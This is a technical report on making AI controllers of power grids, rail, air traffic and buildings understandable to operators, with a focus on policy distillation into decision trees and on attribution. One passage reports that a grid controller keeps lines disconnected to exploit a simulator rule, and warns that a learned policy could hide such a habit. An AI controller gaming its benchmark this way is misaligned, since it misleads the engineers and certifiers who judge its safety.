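# Explaining AI controllers of large dynamic systems to the people who work with them

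## What AI controllers do and what operators need to know about them

An AI controller is a program that has learned to run a physical system, usually by trial and error in a simulator. The system may be a power grid, a region's train traffic, the sectors of an airspace or a building's heating. These are all dynamic systems, which means that their next state depends on their present state and on the actions that people or programs take. Explaining such a controller means turning what it has learned into something people can read and use, such as rules, reasons, concepts or plans. Researchers usually call this branch of explainable AI explainable reinforcement learning, because most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes.

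Operators need the explanations most. They are responsible for the running system and may accept, change or reject what a controller proposes. In a power grid, the operators are the dispatchers who watch the network from a control room day and night.

### A grid controller, step by step

A transmission grid carries electricity over high-voltage lines that meet at substations. Each line has a thermal limit, the current above which it overheats. Its loading is the current it carries divided by that limit, so a loading above 1 is an overload. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes how a widely used simulator handles overloads. The simulator counts how long each line stays overloaded and resets the count when the overload ends. If the count passes an allowance, the line trips, or disconnects, and its power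 moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. A line far enough above its limit trips at once.

One remedy is to change how the grid is connected. A substation in the simulator has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and consumers attach. With everything on one busbar, the substation is a single junction. Moving some elements to the other busbar splits it in two, which changes the routes power takes. This is called topology control. Its advantage, according to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that it has no operating cost, whereas changing the output of generators does. Choosing an action is difficult because there are so many. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, count 405 possible actions on a test grid of only 14 substations, or 203 without duplicates. TU Delft's material for a 2023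 competition gives more than 70,000 actions and more than 4,000 observed quantities for a grid with 118 buses (connection points).

A controller in charge of the grid reads the line loadings every five minutes, the same interval at which human operators get a fresh snapshot, and either leaves the grid alone or reconnects a substation. Its policy is the mapping from what it reads to what it does. The loadings it reads next depend partly on its last action, so the controller and the grid form a closed loop. Each action also limits the next ones. In the simulator, a substation that has just switched cannot switch again for three steps, or 15 minutes.

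The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function p that gives the probability of each next state once the controller takes action a in state s, and a reward function R that scores taking a in s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. Because control rooms seldom know the full state, *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version in which the controller receives observations that only partly reveal the state.

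The total reward over an episode is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, and two value functions measure how a given policy is doing:

- V(s) is the expected return from state s if the controller follows π from then on.
- Q(s, a) is the expected return from state s if the controller takes action a first and follows π afterwards.

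They are linked by the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. An action is worth what it earns at once plus the discounted worth of wherever it is likely to lead.

In an invented example, the reward is 1 for every step on which the grid stays up and γ = 0.99, so a grid that never fails has a return of 100. One line is at 1.04. Action A lowers it to 0.95 but has a 10% risk of causing a blackout after three steps, because it uses up a substation that will be needed for the evening peak. Action B lowers the line only to 0.99, with a 2% risk of the same blackout. A blackout after three steps gives a return of about 2.97. Q is about 90.3 for A and 98.1 for B, so the controller picks B, although A looks better on the next snapshot.

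Survival alone is a workable reward. Zetto and colleagues tried six reward functions on the 14-substation grid, and the simplest, which registers only whether the grid survives, gave the best result. With it, a controller that combines a neural network with a search through possible futures lasted an average of 98.43% of a four-week scenario of 8,064 five-minute steps, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing.

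### Why a learned policy is hard to explain

In a classical controller, an engineer writes the rules that link sensor readings to actions. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) points out that most building automation still works this way, with handcrafted rules that someone sets up once and rarely revises. Power companies have long relied on expert systems, which store specialists' rules of thumb explicitly.

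Krame Kadurha and colleagues built an elaborate modern controller with no learned decision rule. It simulates candidate actions ten minutes ahead and ranks them by a formula. The formula penalises overloads, more heavily as a line gets closer to tripping. It also penalises wasted renewable power and, while the grid is uncongested, changes to generator output. Anyone who can read the formula knows what the controller weighs. On the 118-bus grid, the controller completed 189 of 208 test scenarios. The published algorithm also shows that it keeps selected lines disconnected on purpose to exploit a rule of the simulator. The simulator includes an attacker that knocks out lines, but cancels an attack in any region where one of the target lines is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues openly acknowledge this dependence on the benchmark's rules.

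If a neural network had learned the same habit in training, nobody could have found it by reading the network's policy. The policy consists of many numerical weights, and no single weight represents a line, a limit or an attack. An engineer can compute what the network will do in any state, but the computation does not show why.

Delayed effects make a controller's actions even harder to explain. When a program classifies a photograph, an explanation can point to the part of the picture that most influenced the result, and a person can look at it and judge. The reasons for action B in the example above are not visible in the loadings at the moment of choice, because they are a blackout that probably will not happen a quarter of an hour later and the further actions that the controller would take in the meantime, since Q assumes that it keeps following its policy. Explaining one action fully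 therefore means explaining some of the actions after it. Zech and colleagues note that in buildings, a room's temperature responds late to a new setpoint, and that sunlight, humidity and air flow, none of which the controller sets directly, also affect the result. An operator who judges actions by what happens next will reject some good ones and accept some bad ones.

### Who asks what

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, published up to 2024, and sorted them by the target of the explanation: the policy as a whole, one sequence of interactions between controller and system, or a single action in a given situation. On a power grid, an operator may ask how the controller generally treats overloads near the coast, why it switched four substations between six and seven last night, or why it wants to split this substation now. These categories can overlap. If a controller consists of readable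 rules, those rules also explain each of its actions, but Saulières classifies such work under the policy because the explanation of the action follows from the rules.

The question that matters depends on who is asking. An operator in the middle of a shift mostly needs to understand a single action, and has little time. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes the "last time to decide", the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect before, say, an overloaded line disconnects itself. An explanation that arrives after that moment is useless, however accurate. Operators also have knowledge that the controller lacks. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed grid layouts, asked whether they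 would switch to them and, if not, why, and turned the objections into constraints for the software.

Engineers who train and maintain a controller have more time and broader concerns. They need to know how a change in the algorithm or the trained policy affects the whole system, and whether the controller has learned something like the disconnected-lines trick. Certifiers and regulators have to decide whether a controller may run and, after an accident, reconstruct what it did. They need grounds for trusting decisions that nobody has seen it make, so Mussi, Losapio and colleagues ask for certification and for formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system stays within stated bounds.

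Researchers disagree about how much operators need to understand AI controllers. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues write that operators in tactical roles are typically not computer scientists and may not need to grasp the underlying algorithms, provided that the controller's actions are safe. Zech and colleagues call explainability a prerequisite for adoption in buildings, because facility managers are responsible for comfort and safety, must be able to override the controller and explain its failures to tenants, and will switch off a system they do not trust. Part of this disagreement is resolved by distinguishing between understanding the algorithm and understanding a decision, since a dispatcher can work without knowing how the algorithm works and still want to know why it chose a particular action. The condition that the actions be safe is harder to deal with, because in many control rooms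 the operator is the one who has to establish that they are.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) discussed process plants where automatic control handled normal running and people stepped in when something went wrong. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over from it when necessary, but automation undermines the ability to do either.

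Taking over from the controller requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner and set it oscillating. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people gain and keep it by acting and seeing the results. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over suddenly has no time to do so. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than average from an operator whose skill has faded. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

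Operators also have difficulty monitoring the computer. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The computer is used because it decides faster and on more dimensions than a person can, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear what standard to use if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place.

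Bainbridge's paper is a few pages long and rests on plant experience and a handful of studies, so it is more an argument than a measurement. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, writing about today's grids, railways and airspace, nevertheless repeat its central findings that passive supervisors quickly lose vigilance and that unused skills disappear. The argument applies more strongly to learned controllers, because Bainbridge had in mind computers whose decision rules someone had specified, and a neural policy has no specified rule to compare its decisions with.

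She also anticipated much of the later debate about design. She concluded that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a pace, that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace where the disagreement begins. Her other remedies were to have operators control the system by hand for part of every shift, or practice on simulators. She also cited an experiment in which computer advice made performance worse because operators still made their own decisions and then had to check the computer's as well.

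### What is in service

Few learned controllers are in use in 2026, which makes all this less urgent. The fullest inventory for grids is *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025), a review by NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator. It found that 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had software for choosing grid layouts partly developed and in operation, with savings of up to $100 million. But most of this software is mathematical optimisation. Only a handful of operators had begun to introduce machine learning, and the tools stayed in test environments or gave the control room limited support, often through a separate team that ran the simulations and advised its operators. No product handled thermal, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis from TU Delft, reports that the AI-based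 tools that have reached control rooms, such as GridOptions at the Dutch operator TenneT, only give advice. The high survival rates reported for learned controllers all come from simulation.

Rail and air traffic are further behind. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues described rail dispatching in 2024 as a mainly manual task with software support. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues later reported that railway companies are exploring degrees of automation, from joint decisions to systems that reschedule trains on their own. Signalling limits the risk of rescheduling because it works independently and keeps trains apart whatever the scheduler does. In air traffic, supervisors alone decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace, with no integrated tool to support them.

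Real trials of AI controllers are furthest along in buildings, perhaps because mistakes there rarely endanger anyone. Zech and colleagues cite industrial deployments that report energy savings across whole portfolios of buildings, though they still call field deployments rare. In their own project, reinforcement learning controls heating, ventilation and lighting in a working university building. Early experiments looked promising in simulation, but the gap between simulation and reality was larger than the team expected. Industrial plants, the setting Bainbridge wrote about, are outside the scope of all these reviews, so we can't tell from them how common learned controllers are there.

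Much of the European work on AI for grids, rail and air traffic is done in AI4REALNET, a research project with a budget of about €4 million, running from October 2023 to March 2027. Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the Swiss and German railways and Portugal's air navigation service. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes three arrangements the project plans for: full human control, "co-learning", in which people and AI learn from each other, and full control by a trustworthy AI. The project aims to develop decision methods for all three and validate them in open simulators, one each for grids, railways and air traffic. By September 2025 it had built a common interface for AI recommendations and settled on 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators, including measures of operators' trust and workload. *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator,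 Bessa, gives April 2026 as the date for integrating the grid components on a machine at RTE, a step towards the control room but still far from running a grid.

### Four positions

Few learned controllers are in service, so the choice of how to make them understandable is still open, and researchers disagree about it. Some would replace the neural network with readable rules, decision trees or equations that run the system. Others would keep the network for its performance and explain each decision. A smaller group wants to extract what the controller has discovered and teach it to operators. Some designers would show operators the controller's plan and its expected consequences in terms they already use, without explaining the controller's internal reasoning.

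Ways of explaining AI controllers differ on four questions. The first is whether the explanation matches what the controller computes and does. This is easy to guarantee when the controller is itself a set of rules, but hard when a separate explanation accompanies a neural network. The second is whether the explanation stays readable when a grid has thousands of measurements and tens of thousands of possible actions. The third is whether operators make better decisions with the explanation than without it, which is uncertain; Mussi, Metelli and colleagues say that evidence is limited. The fourth is whether a certifier could use the knowledge extracted from a controller to catch a dangerous policy before it controls a real system.

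## The case for replacing the controller with rules people can read

Engineers can avoid having to explain a neural controller by replacing it with one that people can read. They train a neural network in a simulator, where it can try far more actions than any person could, and then transfer what it has learned to a set of rules, a decision tree or a formula. Only this readable version is used in the control room. Operators can read the controller itself, so they don't need a separate explanation that matches it, and an engineer who finds a bad rule can change it.

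### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of keeping a model that nobody can read and explaining it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the second model agreed with the first in every case, it could replace the first. So as long as the unreadable model stays in use, its explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

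A model built to imitate another can match its outputs and still misrepresent how it works. Rudin describes models that use age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in her data, so an imitation could use race, make nearly the same predictions, and lead a judge to believe that the original model depends on race when it does not. Her argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a whole model. Someone who wants to know why a controller took one particular action may need much less than an imitation of the whole controller.

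A readable model also makes it easier to add knowledge it lacks. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects many judges do not know this, and they could see it at once if the model were open. Grid operators are in a similar position when they know about a storm or a repair crew that the controller has no data on.

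Rudin calls it a myth that people must accept unreadable models to get accuracy, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as ages or inspection results. She helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from trouble tickets, inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The large gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. The most accurate models were sparse, meaning that they used few inputs. In another of her cases, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

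She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid deploying a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

This evidence all concerns prediction, and control is harder. A model that predicts cable failures can learn from records of past failures, but no record lists the right switching action for every state of a grid, because an action's value depends on what the controller does afterwards. Trees are also hard to train by trial and error. Training adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, but a small change to a tree's yes/no test usually has no effect on the action and occasionally reverses it. Searching through all possible trees is impractical because their number grows combinatorially with depth (*SPOT*, 2025).

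A neural network can learn by trial and error, and its decisions then supply the missing record of good actions. Rudin accepts unreadable models as part of discovery, as long as they are not the end product.

### Distillation step by step

A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests on the inputs, such as whether the loading of a certain line is above 0.9. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which names an action. Distillation trains such a tree, the student, on the decisions of a trained controller, the teacher. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, set out the usual procedure:

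1. Run the teacher in the simulator and collect the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action that the teacher takes there.
3. Fit a tree to these pairs of states and actions.
4. Run the tree in the simulator and collect the states that it reaches.
5. Label the new states with the actions that the teacher would have taken, and add them to the earlier data.
6. Fit a new tree to all the data, and repeat from step 4 for a set number of rounds.

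A standard algorithm called CART usually fits the tree. It tries tests on the inputs and keeps the one that best separates the actions. To measure how mixed a group of states is, CART commonly uses 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of states in the group labeled with action k. A group split evenly between two actions scores 0.5, a 90–10 group scores 0.18, and a group with only one action scores 0. CART then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. Because it always takes the best test at each step, it may miss a smaller tree that starts with a less promising test.

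Researchers call the procedure behaviour cloning if it stops after step 3, and DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, if it runs the full loop. They developed DAgger because a student that deviates slightly from its teacher soon reaches states the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to follow and its errors can build up. Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to neural teachers and found that behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger both on classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on simulated robots.

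### Giving more weight to dangerous states

DAgger gives every disagreement with the teacher equal weight. But many actions are harmless on a lightly loaded grid, while a single wrong action may cause a blackout on a stressed one. A small tree cannot get every state right, so its training should prioritize the dangerous ones. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm based on this idea.

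They start from what a student's choice costs in a given state:

V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

V and Q are the teacher's value functions, so Q(s, π(s)) is the return if the student π chooses the next action and the teacher takes over again afterwards. Added up over the states that the student visits, these costs equal the whole difference in return between teacher and student. The cost depends on what the student does, however, and the student does not exist until someone has trained it. VIPER therefore uses the largest possible cost as the weight of the state:

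w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Suppose the teacher always takes the better of two actions. In one state the Q-values are 10 and 9.8, so V(s) is 10, the weight is 0.2, and the student's choice hardly matters. In another state the Q-values are 10 and −50, so the weight is 60. VIPER trains each new tree on a random sample of all the data collected so far, drawn with probabilities proportional to the weights. The second state is therefore 300 times as likely to be drawn as the first, and CART chooses the tree's tests mainly to get that state right.

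Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with plain DAgger on the video game Pong, describing each state by seven numbers such as the position and speed of the ball. Both methods produced trees that scored a perfect 21, but VIPER's tree had 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) and DAgger's had 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On the pole-balancing task, a tree with one test and two leaves achieved a perfect score. Smaller trees also speed up formal proofs about a controller's behaviour, which were the original purpose of the work.

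The weight is less informative when there are many actions. If a state has Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −50, its weight is 60 even if the student is likely to confuse only the first two actions, whose values differ by 0.1. In a grid with hundreds of possible actions, almost every stressed state probably has at least one disastrous option, so the weights would separate the critical states less sharply than they do in Pong.

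VIPER also requires a teacher with a Q-function, though for teachers without one, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to each action. The teacher also has to be available throughout training to label new states. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) removes the need for an available teacher by training a simple policy, such as a linear one, on a fixed set of recorded decisions. The method uses the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than the teacher's usual behaviour. One part of the training objective trains the student to match the teacher's choices everywhere, and another concentrates on decisions where the advantage is large. The paper's example is a trading policy, where the choice to buy or not usually makes little difference but matters a great deal at the few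 moments when prices jump.

### Programs, equations and local rules

Saulières lists 88 works that make the policy itself readable. Of these, 54 train a readable policy directly and 34 train one to imitate an unreadable policy. Decision trees are the most common form and equations the least common.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fits a decision tree whose tests can combine several inputs, then converts it into a Python program that an engineer can edit. It also argues that a person cannot work through VIPER's larger trees unaided, even though a computer can list the tests behind any action.

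Equations suit controllers whose output is a quantity, such as a force or an amount to buy. Symbolic regression searches through combinations of mathematical operations for a short formula that fits the teacher's decisions. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) applies it to a network that sets how much of an asset a trader should hold to offset the risk of an option. The Black-Scholes formula already gives a standard answer, so the search looks only for the network's learned correction to it. The resulting formulas often preserve the network's results and improve on some measures, but not all. The same approach might work wherever engineers already trust a control law, since they would only have to read and check the correction.

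Differentiable trees get around the problem that yes/no tests are hard to train. Each test sends a state to the left branch with probability

p = σ(α(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of inputs, w holds their weights, b sets the threshold and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The factor α determines how sharp the test is. Because p changes smoothly, the method that trains neural networks can train the tree too. Afterwards, each test keeps only its most heavily weighted input and becomes an ordinary yes/no test.

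*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) replaces a heat pump's neural controller with a decision tree trained to imitate it. The controller reads the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature, and selects one of five power levels. Its reward penalises discomfort and electricity costs. Earlier methods trained full trees, in which every branch is equally deep. This method instead adds one test at a time, at the leaf where the tree's preferences among power levels differ most from the neural controller's. The study built trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. With enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the neural controller's reward than full trees of the same size. The evaluation covered 14 days in one simulated building. The study assumed that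 trees with fewer tests are easier to understand, without asking any users.

A single tree or formula may be too simple for some situations and needlessly complicated for others. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) therefore divides the possible states into regions, each with its own linear formula. Each state belongs to the region with the nearest reference point. The algorithm starts with one region and adds new ones where the current formula's actions score poorly under the teacher's value estimates.

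One of their tests is a car in a valley that is too weak to drive straight up the hill on its right and has to gain momentum by rolling back first. Three regions were enough in one run. Near the bottom of the valley, the force on the car is

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567,

where x is its position and v its velocity. At x = −0.5, a stationary car gets a force of about −0.64, which pushes it to the left, up the opposite slope. If it comes back through the same point at a velocity of 0.03, the force is about +0.55 and pushes it to the right. The large factor on v means that the car mostly accelerates in the direction in which it is already moving. Higher up on the right, the rule is simply to push right at full strength. The formulas are easy to read. The borders between regions are less so, as Deproost and colleagues acknowledge, because they depend only on distance to the reference points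 and do not correspond to any condition that an engineer would write down.

### A tree that controls a small grid

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) tested distillation on a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible actions. They trained the teacher, a neural network with two layers of 256 units, for 200,000 steps with a reward for survival and spare line capacity. They skipped calm periods so that training concentrated on stressed states.

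To collect training data for the students, they ran the teacher and kept only states in which at least one line had a loading above 0.85. For each of these states they drew three actions at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels. They did not use the later rounds of DAgger or VIPER's weights, although the loading threshold also concentrated the data on states that matter. They fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves and, for comparison, a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees. The single tree has 199 nodes, while the forest has 190,628, too many for anyone to read.

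The tree chose the teacher's most probable action in 78.3% of the test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. The forest matched the teacher's first choice in only 63.3%. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the forest averaged over the contradictory labels, while the small tree picked the most common ones.

They then had each controller run the grid in 100 scenarios not used in training. Each scenario lasted up to three weeks, or 6,048 five-minute steps.

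| Controller | Scenarios completed | Average steps survived | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 3 | 1,584 | 1,821 |
| Neural teacher | 37 | 3,884 | 4,530 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 4,728 | 5,584 |
| Random forest | 59 | 4,728 | 5,581 |

The student disagreed with its teacher in about a fifth of the test states and still did much better, partly because the teacher was not very good. At the end of training, the teacher's choices were still about as uncertain as an even draw among four actions, and its estimates of future return accounted for only about 15% of the variation in actual returns. It survived 64% of the time available, which left a lot of room for improvement. Zetto and colleagues' combination of a network and search survived 98.43% of even longer scenarios on a grid of the same size, although the scenarios differ, so the figures are not directly comparable.

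The teacher also chose at random among the actions it rated as plausible, and so sometimes took a poor one, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not report results for a version of the teacher that always takes its most probable action, which would have shown how much of the gain came from removing this randomness and how much from the tree. Concentrating on stressed states probably helped as well, because none of the tree's 100 leaves were used for situations that needed no action.

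The task may also have been simpler than 219 actions suggest. In stressed states, the teacher mostly chooses one of two actions, each of which reconfigures one substation. In the published drawing of the top of the tree, one branch covers 89.6% of the training samples and leads to the more common of the two. The tree and the forest agreed with the teacher to very different degrees, yet their total survival over the 100 scenarios differed by only two steps out of more than 470,000. This suggests that a few recurring switches decided most outcomes. A controller that used only the teacher's most common action would have been a useful comparison.

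Surviving longer did not always mean operating safely. In one scenario that the tree completed, it briefly drove a line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but control room operators might not. In another scenario, all the controllers failed at about the same time. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that the tree is a candidate for decision support and would need hard limits on its actions, checks against possible line failures and a conservative fallback before anyone could deploy it. They also say it needs much less computation than the network, but their timings, which include the simulator, show that it takes only about 5% less time per step.

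Finally, they measured which inputs each controller relies on by shuffling the values of one input at a time and observing the effect. The teacher relies mainly on line loadings, especially that of line 11, while the tree relies mainly on how the grid is connected. The tree's first test checks which busbar a particular element is on. One reason for the difference may be that every training state had a heavily loaded line, which made the loadings less useful for telling states apart.

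The tree would mislead anyone who used it to explain the teacher, as Rudin warns. If it replaces the teacher, the difference matters less, because operators only need to understand the controller that is running. They may prefer rules about connections, since they think about switching in those terms. But a rule based mainly on connections may give the same action under quite different electrical conditions, and be wrong in some of them.

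### Whether readable policies perform worse

The usual objection to readable policies is that they fall behind when tasks get harder, and there is good evidence for it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten neural controllers into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The trees did about as well as the original controllers on most of the simpler tasks, but lost around half the return on two simulated robots that have to run or walk. Kohler and colleagues found the same pattern across their much larger collection, where the small policies almost always matched the original controllers on classic control tasks but on average fell short on robots and Atari games.

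| Task | Readable policy | Its return | Teacher's return | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | About 6 linear rules | 90.8 | 93.7 | Deproost and colleagues |
| Moon landing | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | Tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
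| Walking robot (Walker2d) | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walking robot (BipedalWalker) | About 117 linear rules | 226 | 313 | Deproost and colleagues |

The two results for the running robot depend heavily on the teacher and the size of the tree. Bastani and colleagues' tree kept 96% of its teacher's return, but that teacher was less than half as good as Ringer and Tokic's, and no one could read a tree with 9,757 nodes. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves probably caused their own losses, but even 1,024 leaves are far more than a person can take in. More rules do not always help. When Deproost and colleagues placed new regions at random, the walking robot ended up with about 364 rules and a lower return than with 117.

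Defenders of readable policies can answer that the loss in performance varies greatly between tasks, and that readable policies sometimes perform better. The moon-landing tree outperformed its teacher, perhaps because the teacher had fitted its training too closely. Kohler and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a more readable policy does not necessarily perform worse.

Many trees are also larger than they need to be. Ringer and Tokic remove the least-visited parts of a tree, run it again and undo any removal that lowers the return too much. On a version of the moon-landing task, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average return fell only from 236.5 to 206.4. Results varied too widely between episodes for the exact figures to mean much, but most of the leaves were evidently unnecessary. Pruning a grid controller this way would be riskier, because its rarely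 visited branches may be the ones that handle emergencies, and the test scenarios may not include those emergencies.

Some of the loss may come from copying a network rather than from using a tree. A distilled tree is trained to match the teacher's actions, which is only an indirect way to earn a high return, and turning smooth tests into yes/no tests can change its behaviour again. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree of ordinary yes/no tests by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, so people read the same tree that earned the reward in training. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL is consistently among the best readable models on a set of control tasks and clearly outperforms other tree-learning methods on several of them. This comparison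 covers only readable models, so it does not show that SYMPOL closes the gap to neural networks on the hardest tasks.

Results from walking robots may also transfer poorly to power grids. A robot's joints need finely graded forces, and an ordinary tree can only produce as many different outputs as it has leaves. Switching a substation is a choice from a list, and a busbar switch's position is a category, which suits a tree's yes/no tests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* notes that trees do best in environments of this kind. Generator output is a graded quantity, so a tree that also adjusted generators would lose some of this advantage.

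How far this carries over to real grids is unknown. Dmitruka and Freivalds say that success with 14 substations does not prove that the method scales. The best evidence for readable control of a larger grid comes from Krame Kadurha and colleagues, whose formula for ranking simulated actions on the 118-bus grid involved no distillation. Rudin's stricter rule would still allow a neural controller wherever it clearly beats every readable one. Her weaker rule would require the neural controller's developers to build the best tree or formula they could and publish the difference in performance. Grid companies would then know how many more blackouts or how much lost savings to expect if they chose a controller they can read.

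## The case for keeping the controller and explaining its decisions

When readable policies perform worse than neural networks, as they did on the running and walking robots, many researchers would use the neural network and explain its actions one at a time.

An explanation of one action only has to hold for the present state and others close to it, which is much easier to achieve than imitating the whole policy. An engineer can also check the explanation by changing the state slightly in a simulator and seeing whether the controller reacts as predicted.

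An operator who can read a policy may still not know the reasons for its actions. For example, an operator can trace a switching action through Dmitruka and Freivalds's grid tree and see which conditions led to it, but not what the switch is meant to achieve or what its drawbacks are. Many neural controllers estimate the future return of their actions, and those estimates contain some of the missing information.

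Rudin's warning still applies to explanations from a second model fitted to the controller's decisions. Other methods compute the explanation from the controller's own network or value estimates, so they cannot describe a different controller by mistake. Tests have shown, however, that some of them mislead in other ways.

### Which inputs mattered

Attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a decision. One way to compute the scores uses gradients. If the controller estimates Q-values, the score of input i can be

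∂Q_max / ∂sᵢ,

which is how fast the highest Q-value changes when input i changes slightly and every other input stays the same.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, used this method on a controller that steers one aircraft around a no-fly zone. The aircraft crosses a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, from the middle of the top edge to the middle of the bottom edge. The zone is a circle at the centre of the square, with a radius of 5 nautical miles. At each step, the controller turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right or keeps its heading. Its inputs are six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The controller loses 200 points if the aircraft enters the zone and earns up to 200 if it reaches the target.

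In one sample flight of about 315 steps, the zone and the target both had substantial scores for the first 140 steps. The zone's coordinates dominated between steps 150 and 200, while the aircraft was skirting the zone. After that, the distance to the target dominated.

The test was very simple, with one aircraft, one fixed zone, three actions and no other traffic, and no air traffic controllers looked at the charts. Mehmeti and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. The shift from the zone to the target is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the zone stayed in the same place throughout training, the network never learned what a change in the zone's coordinates would mean. It could have learned to avoid the zone using only the aircraft's coordinates, and a large score for the zone's coordinates would not rule that out.

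The gradient of the highest Q-value also describes the controller's forecast more than its choice. If moving the zone a little closer lowered the Q-values of all three actions by 50, the zone would get a large score, even though the controller would still make the same turn. The gradient of the difference between two actions' Q-values would explain the turn better.

Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory, deal better with inputs that act together. Suppose a grid controller scores a switching action 10 points above average, and only the loading of one line and the hour are unusual. The loading alone would raise the score by 6 and the hour alone by 2, but together they raise it by 10 because a heavily loaded line is more worrying just before the evening peak. If the loading is added first, it contributes 6 and the hour contributes 4. If the hour is added first, it contributes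 2 and the loading contributes 8. Each input's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, so the loading gets 7 and the hour gets 3. The values always add up to the difference from the average, here 10.

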